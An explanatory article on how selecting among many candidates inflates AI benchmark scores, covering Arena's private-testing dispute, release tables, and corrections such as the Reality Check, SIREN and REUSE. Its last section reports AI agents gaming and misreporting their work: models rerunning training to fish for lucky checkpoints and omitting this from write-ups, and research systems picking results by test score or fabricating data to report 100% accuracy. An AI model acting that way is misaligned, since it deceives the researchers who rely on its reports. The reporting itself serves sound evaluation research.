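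The reply adds that the bias disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. It does shrink, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. A 20-point excess based on 3,000 votes would fall to about 10 points after 3,000 new votes and 5 points after 9,000. The excess would be largest around the model's launch, when most people look at the score.

LMArena also points out, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were consistent. This does not answer the charge of selective reporting, because choosing the higher of two scores inflates the result precisely when the difference between them is noise.

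The operators make a stronger argument when they say that finding a better model is a legitimate use of testing. When a company releases its best variant, users get the model that the testing selected. But a provider that tested 27 variants has searched harder than one that tested a single model, and visitors' preferences may not match what other users need.

In a related dispute, the model Meta entered on Arena was not the version it released publicly. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

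Arena's operators replied that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle and that the testing policy had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues showed that providers used private testing unequally, but they did not show that Arena refused anyone. The operators promised to state explicitly in future that all providers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear about this. They also rightly note that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the training experiment does not measure a gain on Arena itself.

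The reply does not resolve the problem of unpublished scores. Arena's first response said that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison objected that vendors could still submit dozens of models and withdraw all but the best. Readers can't estimate how much of a leading score came from selection unless they know how many variants the vendor tested and how each one scored.

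### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena still allows private testing. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 30, 2026), lets every provider test multiple variants, within the site's capacity. Arena privately sends the provider a variant's results once it has at least 1,000 votes, and the provider may withdraw the variant before then. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only the variant a company releases joins the public ranking, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to customers that include model developers.

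Arena has tightened two rules. Once it starts testing a public model, it will complete the test and publish the score. Providers that want a score listed shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

Arena now marks a score as "preliminary" if it includes votes from private testing, and removes the mark once the model has enough new votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this label to September 18, 2025. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had proposed requiring 2,000 new votes when a company tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule applies to any privately tested model but does not specify how many new votes are enough.

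The label warns readers about early scores but doesn't show how many variants the company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants per provider, for instance to three at a time. Neither measure appears in the 2026 policy or in the changelog's entries up to late October. Arena could at least remove the effect of lucky early scores by ranking released models only on votes cast after release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

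### Attempts in developers' release tables

Companies usually release models with a table comparing them with rivals. These tables now often include a rule for handling repeated attempts, but the rule may cover only the company's own results.

Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning system, says that all Gemini scores are pass@1 unless otherwise specified. For smaller benchmarks, Google averages "multiple trials" but does not say how many in its general description of the method. Averaging does not inflate the score, but readers need the number of trials to judge how precise the score is.

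Even a "pass@1" score can leave it unclear how many answers the system generated. If a product generates ten answers internally and returns one, its developer can call that a single attempt. For the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Google ruled this out by defining pass@1 as using no majority voting or parallel computation unless indicated. The corresponding sentence for Deep Think does not include that definition.

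Google took the competing models' results from their developers' own reports unless it noted otherwise. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, it used the result at the highest reasoning setting where one existed and otherwise the best available result. This rule is generous to the competing models, but a row may combine results from several settings, and each result still depends on its developer's rule for repeated attempts.

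The coding scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are averages over five trials at the maximum effort setting unless otherwise noted, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic copied its competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications, so those scores may not be five-trial averages.

The same card shows why a table must identify the system as well as the number of attempts. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic passes some of Fable's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety filter flags them. This happened in 20.9% of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks. R&D World (2026) lists the results on version 2.1 as 88.0 for Mythos and 84.3 for Fable. Fable users get the safety filter too, so 84.3 is the relevant score for them.

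OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 in the same comparison with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own program for running coding agents. Fable's 0.9-point lead may therefore reflect differences in the surrounding program and the attempt rule as well as the difference between the models.

Outside evaluators can apply the same rule about attempts to every model. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives pass@1 and an uncertainty range for each of five models on a software-engineering benchmark. Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2, and the other four scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, each with a range of slightly over ±6 points. Fable 5's lead is well outside those ranges, but the order of the other four is uncertain. The effort settings Mercor lists for those four vary from "High" to "Max", so the table still compares models at different settings.

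## Correcting the score of a selected winner

If 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best will get about 66 right. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) uses classifiers like these to distinguish the highest score in a group from the true performance of the group's best classifier, and argues that public contests face the same problem. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the winner again or by testing whether luck could explain its lead.

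### Rescoring on held-out data

The simplest correction is to choose a winner, stop changing it, and run it on questions that played no part in the choice. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's score on questions of that kind, even if nobody recorded how many candidates were tried. For example, a winner that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get about 50 of 100 new questions right, however high its original score was.

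Testing the winner on new questions no longer corrects its score once researchers see the result, change the system, and test it again on the same questions, because those questions are then part of the selection.

Holding out data also reduces precision. If researchers split 500 questions into two halves, one for choosing and one for scoring, the standard error of a score near 50% rises from 2.2 points to 3.2, and the choice becomes less reliable too. Researchers can recover some of the precision by cross-fitting, which means choosing on one half and scoring on the other, swapping the halves, and averaging the results over many random splits. Different splits may produce different winners, so the average describes the procedure of choosing with half the data.

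*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) used cross-fitting to test whether 12 prompt-optimizer searches had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned. A prompt optimizer tries many versions of a language model's instructions and keeps the best. When Marchenko and Somov picked the best prompt from each search's archive by its test score, it beat the returned prompt by 2.1 points on average. When they picked it on one half of the test and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, over 200 splits, the difference was −0.1 points (95% interval −1.1 to 1.1). The apparent loss was therefore selection inflation, at least on average. One search still had a gap of 4.7 points after cross-fitting, but a single search gave too little data to distinguish that from chance (p = 0.15).

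### Nested cross-validation

Small datasets may not have enough cases to set any aside. Cross-validation lets every case serve for both training and testing, but the lowest cross-validation error among many configurations is as biased as any other selected score. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated this on artificial data in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could do better than guessing. They compared the error of the tuned classifier with the error from a nested procedure, which has two loops:

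1. Divide the data into, say, five folds and set one aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other four folds, using cross-validation within them to choose a configuration.
3. Train the chosen configuration on those four folds and test it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each fold and average the five test scores.

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that the ordinary estimate was considerably too optimistic, while the estimate from nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. It also tested several methods on random noise. Nested cross-validation and a plain split into training and test data stayed at chance level for every sample size, and only methods that pooled training and test data gave inflated results. Nested cross-validation was in use before it had that name, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification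 models* traces the procedure to the statistician Stone.

The average across the five folds estimates how well the search procedure performs with slightly less data than is available. It isn't the score of any one model, because each fold may select a different configuration. The estimate is useful to a reader who plans to run the same search on a new problem.

Nested cross-validation has to be fully automatic, because every step that uses the data must run again inside each fold. If a researcher picked the input columns after looking at the whole dataset, the outer folds have already influenced the model. The method also requires many more training runs. With 20 configurations and five folds in each loop, the search alone takes 500 runs, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation. This is practical for a small classifier but rarely for a large language model.

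### Holm's correction for many comparisons

Researchers may instead keep the original scores and test which candidates really beat a baseline. When there is no difference, a significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one of 20 comparisons on average. Over 36 independent comparisons of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 84%.

The statistician Sture Holm published a correction in 1979 that uses only the p-values of the m comparisons. It sorts them from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. Every comparison before that point is significant. If four candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.30, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant.

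The procedure keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, regardless of how the comparisons are related. This requires each p-value to be valid and m to include every comparison made. A researcher who tests 36 prompts but corrects only for the five most promising has not accounted for choosing those five from the 36.

Holm's correction identifies which candidates are significant but doesn't adjust their scores, so a winner that passes may still have an inflated score. It is also stricter than necessary when candidates are similar. Ten near-identical prompts are only slightly more likely than one to produce a lucky high score, but the correction still adjusts for ten.

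### The Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test that takes such resemblances into account. Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw conclusions, which is hard to avoid in economics because there is usually only one history to study. The Reality Check needs the result of every candidate, and of the baseline, on every test item:

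1. Calculate each candidate's gain over the baseline and note the largest.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the old items, putting each item back before drawing the next. Use this same set for every candidate and the baseline.
3. Calculate each candidate's gain on the new set and subtract the gain it had on the original set.
4. Record the largest of these centred gains.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.

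The p-value is the share of recorded maxima that are at least as large as the gain noted in step 1. The average of the maxima is the chance baseline, and Marchenko and Somov call the 95th percentile of the maxima the noise ceiling.

Step 3 simulates the case where no candidate is better than the baseline. A candidate that gained 2.0 points on the original test will gain about 2.0 on average in the resamples. If it gains 2.9 in one of them, the extra 0.9 comes from which items were drawn. Using the same items for every candidate preserves the correlations between their scores, so nearly identical candidates rise and fall together and add little to the maximum. Unlike the formula c(N) × s, the resampling does not assume independent candidates, normal scores or equal spreads.

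Subtracting the chance baseline from the winner's score can overcorrect it. The baseline applies when the candidates differ only by luck. If one candidate is far better than the others, it will win whether or not it is lucky, so its score will be hardly inflated.

The test also depends on a complete pool of candidates. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) objects that researchers often don't know how many candidates they tried, especially when earlier results guided later attempts. Researchers can leave out candidates that they rejected on separate validation data and never scored on the test items.

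Resampling single items assumes they are independent, which is reasonable for most question sets but not for daily prices. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a program for statistical forecasting, therefore resamples blocks of consecutive observations when the data are ordered in time.

Weak candidates can make the test too cautious. Adding poor and irrelevant candidates may reduce the chance of a significant result, according to nm.dev's *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011). Their noise can raise the recorded maxima even though they have no prospect of winning. A 2005 refinement by the economist Peter Hansen divides each gain by its standard error, so erratic candidates no longer dominate. It also centres the gains differently, which makes the test better at detecting real gains, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026).

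The Reality Check concerns only the apparent best candidate and, according to *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019), does not try to identify as many successful candidates as possible. Romano and Wolf's stepwise version, published in 2005, tries to do so.

### Testing the best of 36 prompts

In their main study, Marchenko and Somov applied the Reality Check to prompts for Gemma 3 12B, a small language model from Google, on three tasks. The first was to label online comments from the CivilComments dataset as toxic or not. They divided these comments into eight groups by the identity each comment mentions. The second task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using ten genres of text from the MultiNLI dataset. The third was to label toxic comments in six languages.

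Each pool contained the final prompts from several optimizers and 11 copies of the starting prompt, each with one line changed to make the model stricter or more lenient. Within each group, the researchers averaged the model's accuracy on the two possible labels. A prompt's score was its lowest group average, a common measure of whether a system treats groups of people or kinds of text evenly. The researchers drew 4,000 resamples for each benchmark.

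| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Largest gain over the starting prompt (points) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Noise ceiling (points) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Reality Check p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| Prompts significant after Holm's correction | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The 1.9-point gain on CivilComments is smaller than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 prompts would gain on average by luck alone, yet a paper could have reported it as an improvement. Many of the prompts made the model more likely or less likely to call a comment toxic, which raised accuracy on one label and lowered it on the other, but no prompt significantly improved accuracy on the test as a whole.

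The MultiNLI gain passed. It would also narrowly pass Holm's correction for testing three benchmarks, which requires the smallest of the three p-values to be at most 0.0167.

With s estimated from the average width of the confidence intervals, the formula for independent candidates gives chance baselines of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.9 points. The formula agrees with the resampling on CivilComments but is about 50% too high on the other two datasets. The prompts' gains were probably more strongly correlated on those two, because the same group was usually the worst for every prompt.

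A chance baseline can also mislead if it is calculated from a different pool than the one the winner was selected from. Before running the optimizers on the six languages, Marchenko and Somov used the one-line changes to estimate a noise ceiling of 3.1 points. The largest gain was 3.4 points, which would have looked significant against that estimate. But optimized prompts change more of the model's answers than one-line changes do, so their scores are noisier. The ceiling for the optimized prompts was 4.4 points, higher than the largest gain.

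### A second selection inside the score

Choosing the worst group also means selecting from noisy scores. Each group contains only part of the test, and different groups may come last for different prompts. These two effects made the chance baseline about three times as high as for accuracy on the whole test. On CivilComments, the group that scored worst in the original data was the worst in fewer than half of the resamples.

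The same selection can hide a real gain. Amharic was the weakest of the six languages under the starting prompt, at 72.1%. One optimized prompt raised it to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the new minimum, so the reported worst-group gain was 2.4 points and was not significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both the gain in the initially worst group and the gain in the minimum.

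A benchmark that divides its examples into many small groups can miss improvements that would be detected if the same data were analyzed together. On the whole MultiNLI test, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt. The researchers then randomly divided the same answers into ten groups. The average gain did not change, but each group had a tenth of the data, so the confidence intervals became about three times as wide, and the typical number of significant gains fell to zero.

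### Gains that did not move to other models

Four prompts significantly improved the group that was worst at the start. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on two models with similar accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The table gives the gains in points, and an asterisk marks those that were significant after Holm's correction.

| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
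|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA optimizer, first run, Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA optimizer, second run, Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE optimizer, hardest MultiNLI genre | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA optimizer, hardest MultiNLI genre | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

None of the gains held on either model, and all eight differences from the Gemma results were significant. Selection inflation alone can't explain this, because a lucky gain should shrink towards zero when remeasured, and three of these results were significant losses. The optimizers had probably fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes.

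The Reality Check could not have detected the problem, because it resamples questions and always uses the same model. Checking the prompts on another model cost less than $2.50 per benchmark. The evidence covers only four prompts on two yes-or-no tasks, so it shows that such gains can fail to transfer but not how often.

### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, address a practical gap between these methods. A single held-out split gives a noisy score, nested cross-validation requires running the search many times, and the Reality Check gives no corrected score. Their procedure, called SIREN, starts after a search has finished and needs a set of questions that the search did not use:

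1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search produced.
2. Split the unused questions at random into two halves.
3. Score the candidates on the first half and give each a weight that rises with its score.
4. Score the candidates on the second half and take their weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

If candidate k scores sₖ on the first half, its weight is

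exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole shortlist and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. This is soft selection, and it corresponds to a user who picks a candidate at random with these probabilities. A hard maximum would give all the weight to the highest score.

To calculate a confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each question contributed to the result. A question can affect the weights when it falls in the first half of a split and the scores when it falls in the second. SIREN multiplies each contribution by a random number, adds them up, and repeats this 2,000 times to measure how much the total varies. The interval therefore includes uncertainty from both the selection and the final scores. In one test, this took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 milliseconds for resampling the questions and repeating all the splits.

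The benefit is clearest in a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions. The highest score was 4.3 points too high on average. A conventional 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49.3% of the time and was too high whenever it missed. SIREN's interval contained the true value 94.4% of the time.

Soft selection is used because a few questions can change which of two nearly tied candidates wins, and the interval calculation can't account for that abrupt change. With a hard maximum, coverage fell to 89.8% when the better candidate had a small lead, while soft selection kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

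### What the MMLU-Pro experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models with two search programs and four search budgets, which made 176 combinations across the two subjects. For each combination, they calculated a reference value by applying the soft selection rule to 100,000 random splits. They counted how often each method agreed with the reference about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

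| Subject and search program | Highest score minus reference (points) | SIREN minus reference (points) | Highest score agrees | SIREN agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

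Most of these differences of 1 to 3 points probably come from how the reference weights the candidates, not from selection inflation. The experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, so two candidates that score 30% and 40% receive weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the highest score exceeds it partly because some prompts really are better than others. A user who deploys the best prompt would keep that part of the gain.

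The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and also compare each method with a target based on its own selection rule. In that analysis, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and each was right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. This analysis probably errs in the opposite direction, understating how far the highest score would fall on new questions, because it treats the observed table of answers as the truth and the highest score comes from that same table. The simulations are better evidence for SIREN than either set of MMLU-Pro comparisons.

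SIREN's guarantees also apply only to the finished search and its frozen shortlist. Another run of the same search could produce a different shortlist, and the interval does not include that variation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rerunning a search ten times on law questions. SIREN's estimate from one run was 35.0%, and the prompts selected by the ten runs averaged 35.2% on separate questions. These figures are close, but the experiment was too small to show that they agree to within a point. The 95% interval for the difference between the soft rule from the one run and the selected prompts from all ten was −3.0 to 1.9 points.

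### Extra search can survive every correction

One of the SIREN simulations compared two systems whose candidates were all equally good, one with 50 candidates and the other with three. When the systems were compared by their highest scores on the same questions, the one with 50 candidates came out ahead 94.0% of the time, close to the 50/53 expected from interchangeable scores. Rescoring both winners on new questions would remove this advantage.

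When candidates differ in quality, as in the earlier comparison of 100 configurations with five, the lead from a longer search is real, so it can remain after rescoring on new questions, nested cross-validation and the Reality Check.

An optimizer called PRIME produced the best CivilComments prompt, using 972 labelled training examples while most of its rivals used 360. Its gain could have been due to chance. Marchenko and Somov note that even if the gain had been significant, nobody could have told whether it came from PRIME's search method or the additional labels.

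## Automated searches that reuse the same benchmark

The corrections in the previous section apply to a fixed list of candidates, but an automated search creates its candidates as it runs. A program or an AI agent proposes a change to the current system, scores it on a benchmark, keeps it if the score rises, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Prompt optimizers and agents that rewrite their own tools work this way. After a few hundred rounds, the same benchmark questions have influenced both which candidates were created and which one was selected.

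### Three sources of false gains

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three reasons why such a search may accept a change that does not help:

- **Choosing within a round.** If the search tries eight equally good candidates and takes the best, luck will usually put that candidate ahead of the current system.
- **Testing over many rounds.** With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, there are 1,600 tests. If no candidate is better, tests at the 5% level will still approve about 80.
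- **Adapting to earlier scores.** The search writes later candidates in response to scores on the same questions that it will use to test them.

Picking the best candidate and testing repeatedly would cause errors even if every round used new questions. Researchers can correct for both by accounting for the number of tests, either with Holm's correction or with the simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. But both corrections need valid p-values, and an ordinary p-value assumes that nobody used the test questions to design the candidate.

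Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a program has 101 classifiers that answer at random. The program is told only whether each classifier scored above 50%. It reverses the answers of every classifier that did not, then takes a majority vote of all 101 on each question. The vote will get about 60% of the benchmark right, but only 50% of new questions. The best of the original classifiers would score about 54% on the benchmark.

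The program has scored 102 classifiers, so Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/102, or about 0.0005. The combined classifier's score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰, well below that limit. The correction fails because it counts only the classifiers that the program scored, not those it could have built. Each of the 101 pieces of feedback had two possible outcomes, so the program could have built any of 2¹⁰¹ combined classifiers, and it used the feedback to choose one that suited these questions. Dividing 0.05 by 2¹⁰¹ gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻³², far below the combined classifier's p-value.

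### How REUSE counts possible histories

REUSE, the procedure that Sun and colleagues propose, applies this kind of counting to a whole search. After each round, the search receives only REUSE's decision about which candidate to accept, if any, and no scores or results on individual tasks. Later candidates can therefore depend on the evaluation tasks only through the list of past decisions, and researchers can count the possible lists.

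When tasks are scored pass or fail, REUSE applies a paired sign test to the tasks that exactly one of the two systems passes. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it wins each of these tasks with a probability of at most one half. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these tasks, would give at least as many heads as the candidate has wins. For example, 65 wins out of 100 give p = 0.0018.

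An accepted candidate replaces the current system, which the paper calls a promotion. Suppose r promotions have occurred before round t, with K candidates in each round. The promotions could have fallen in C(t − 1, r) different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, r) × K^r possible histories. Each history leads to a particular current system and K particular new candidates. REUSE gives every one of these comparisons an error budget of

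δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (r + 1)(r + 2) × C(t − 1, r) × K^(r+1)],

where α is the error allowed for the whole run, such as 5%. The terms t(t + 1) and (r + 1)(r + 2) divide α among the rounds and the possible numbers of promotions. The budgets of all comparisons that could ever arise add up to no more than α. With a probability of at least 95%, every promotion in the run is therefore a real improvement on tasks of the same kind.

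In the experiments, half of each budget went to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. With eight candidates per round, a first-round candidate must then win at least 67 of 100 disagreements. By round 200, after three promotions, there are about 660 million possible histories, and a candidate must win at least 91 of 100.

Part of this strictness is unavoidable. For a broad class of rules that accept a candidate above a set threshold, Sun and colleagues prove that the threshold must rise with the number of promotions at roughly this rate. Otherwise, a search that receives only accept-or-reject decisions can collect changes that happen to suit the evaluation tasks and combine them into a useless candidate that passes. The proof concerns a search designed to exploit the rule, but an ordinary search may do much less harm.

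The guarantee also requires that the evaluation tasks played no part in development. This condition fails if a language model proposes the changes and its training data included the benchmark, or if a researcher looks at the hidden scores and restarts the search with better instructions.

### What REUSE cost on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested the procedure on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of tree cover on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's type, inputs or settings. Every run reused an evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, with 30 seeds at each size. They measured real gains on 50,000 other examples that no search could access, and called a promotion false if it brought no gain there.

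The table shows five of the eight rules. "Best of eight" accepts the candidate with the largest positive gain. "Elite" does the same but starts each round from one of the four best configurations so far. The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style rule divides that 5% by 1,600. Gains are in percentage points.

| Rule | Real gain, 2,000 examples | False promotions | Real gain, 10,000 examples | False promotions |
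|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 7.04 | 75 of 390 | 7.19 | 71 of 426 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 89 of 429 | 6.85 | 59 of 410 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

REUSE made no false promotions, while up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the other rules. Its final gain was within 0.04 points of the best alternative's at both sizes.

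But simply taking the best of eight produced an equally good final classifier on average, despite 146 false promotions. The worst of these lost only 0.89 points, and real improvements outweighed the losses. REUSE's benefit was a more accurate record of the search. The best-of-eight rule overstated its final gain by 0.43 points on the 2,000 reused examples and by 0.15 on the 10,000, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for REUSE.

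The close match in final gains is also less precise than it looks, because the difference between REUSE and the best-of-eight rule had a standard error of 0.25 points with 2,000 examples. Four of the 30 REUSE runs gained between 9.67 and 10.80 points, while the other 26 averaged 6.5. No run under any other rule gained more than 7.44.

REUSE used a different search procedure as well as a different test. In the main experiment, its language model improved a draft on 20,000 separate development examples and only occasionally submitted it to the evaluation set. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, it did so about four times per run. Fewer tests mean fewer possible histories, so if the search submits one draft at a time, a fifth test after three promotions requires 72 wins out of 100 instead of 91. A draft can also accumulate several changes before it has to pass, which may explain the four unusually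 good runs.

The team also tried a version without drafts that tested one candidate in every round. It made no false promotions, but it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 examples and 100 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule. Much of REUSE's performance therefore came from its use of the development data.

The Bonferroni-style rule ignores adaptation but also made no false promotions, so the experiment does not show that adaptation caused errors that an ordinary correction would have missed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark reuse often causes less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. The reason to count histories is the guarantee, which Bonferroni's correction cannot give when the search adapts to the scores.

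The final test mattered more when the development data were weak. Over ten runs with only 500 development examples and a looser screen, REUSE accepted 47 drafts and rejected all nine that gave no improvement. A version that accepted every draft made six false promotions.

REUSE can also give a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. Comparing the final system directly with the original gave an average minimum of 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 with 10,000. The real gains were 7.0 and 7.2. Authors could safely publish these minimums, but they would look small next to the gain of about 7.5 points that the best-of-eight rule showed on the 2,000 reused examples.

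### Measuring gains in a model that did not change

A search can also appear to succeed because of how researchers measure its progress. In self-training, a language model generates answers, a filter keeps some of them, and the model trains on those before the next round. Researchers increasingly judge the result by which individual problems the model has gained or lost the ability to solve. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many such changes appear when the model has not changed. The researchers took a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, that had not been through self-training and ran it through the same evaluation as the trained models. Its results serve as the null for each statistic, like the chance baseline in earlier sections.

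One common statistic counts a problem as newly reached if the original model failed all of its attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. The team ran 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics competitions. In the first evaluation, the original model failed every attempt at 25 of them. In a second evaluation, the same model solved seven of those 25, so the statistic would have counted 28% of them as newly reached without any training.

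In that single comparison, each of the seven had exactly one correct answer, so requiring two seemed to solve the problem. But every experiment in the study had begun by evaluating the untrained model, which gave the team 11 evaluations and 110 ordered pairs without extra runs. Across these pairs, the average false gain was 17.6% with one correct answer required and still 5.8% with two. A self-trained model that scored 4.8% on the stricter measure had therefore done no better than an untrained one. Even four evaluations were too few to estimate the false gain reliably, because estimates from different sets of four ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%.

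Xu and colleagues then pooled all 11 evaluations, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem separately for improvement. They limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the problems flagged as improved. When they treated each evaluation of an untrained model in turn as if it came from a trained one, the test flagged no problem as improved.

Results still depended heavily on the training seed. The team compared self-training on majority-vote answers with distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers.

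| Training method | Seed | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | +3.3 | 19 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −1.5 | 4 |
| Majority vote | 2 | +0.7 | 4 |
| Distillation | 0 | +13.0 | 36 |
| Distillation | 1 | +14.7 | 37 |
| Distillation | 2 | +15.8 | 33 |

If only seed 0 were reported, majority-vote training would appear to improve almost a third of the problems. With each of the other two seeds it improved four problems, and with one of them it lowered overall accuracy. But the advantage of distillation held for every seed.

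The ranking of two self-training methods also reversed between seeds. On another set of mathematics problems, the team counted how many problems each model lost for every one it gained. Across three seeds, the ratios were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 for majority voting and 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45 for STaR, which keeps answers that match the known solution. Majority voting therefore looked less harmful than STaR with the first seed and more harmful with the other two. Combining the problems from the two later seeds gives p = 0.0076, but the team did not rely on that figure because testing many problems does not make up for having so few training runs. The study covers one family of models and three rounds of light training, so it doesn't show what longer self-training can achieve.

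### When an AI agent reports its own search

Some AI agents now both run experiments and write them up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. The evaluators compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

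After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models had reported larger gains because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its final write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention its own reruns.

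Owen and Bye excluded the gains from these reruns, which they could do only because they had checked the work behind each submission. They leave open whether the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The test used a single research task, so it can't show how often agents do this.

Selecting results after the fact can also be built into a system. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out a machine learning project and write the paper. Both use a language model to choose among completed experiments, and that model has access to the test scores.

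To find out whether the test scores affected the choice, the researchers collected 20 projects with five experiments each. At first, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. Each system chose ten times per project under both conditions.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
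|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same experiments both times. The ten choices within a project are not independent, so the paper's significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence, but the shift in The AI Scientist v2 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Developers could prevent selection on test scores by hiding them until the system has made its final choice.

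Luo and colleagues found other undisclosed choices. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best known score on each benchmark, 47.1% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not. In another experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the labels so that valid test accuracy could not go much above 80% or 70%. Three of the system's 20 runs reported 100% accuracy after the system used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

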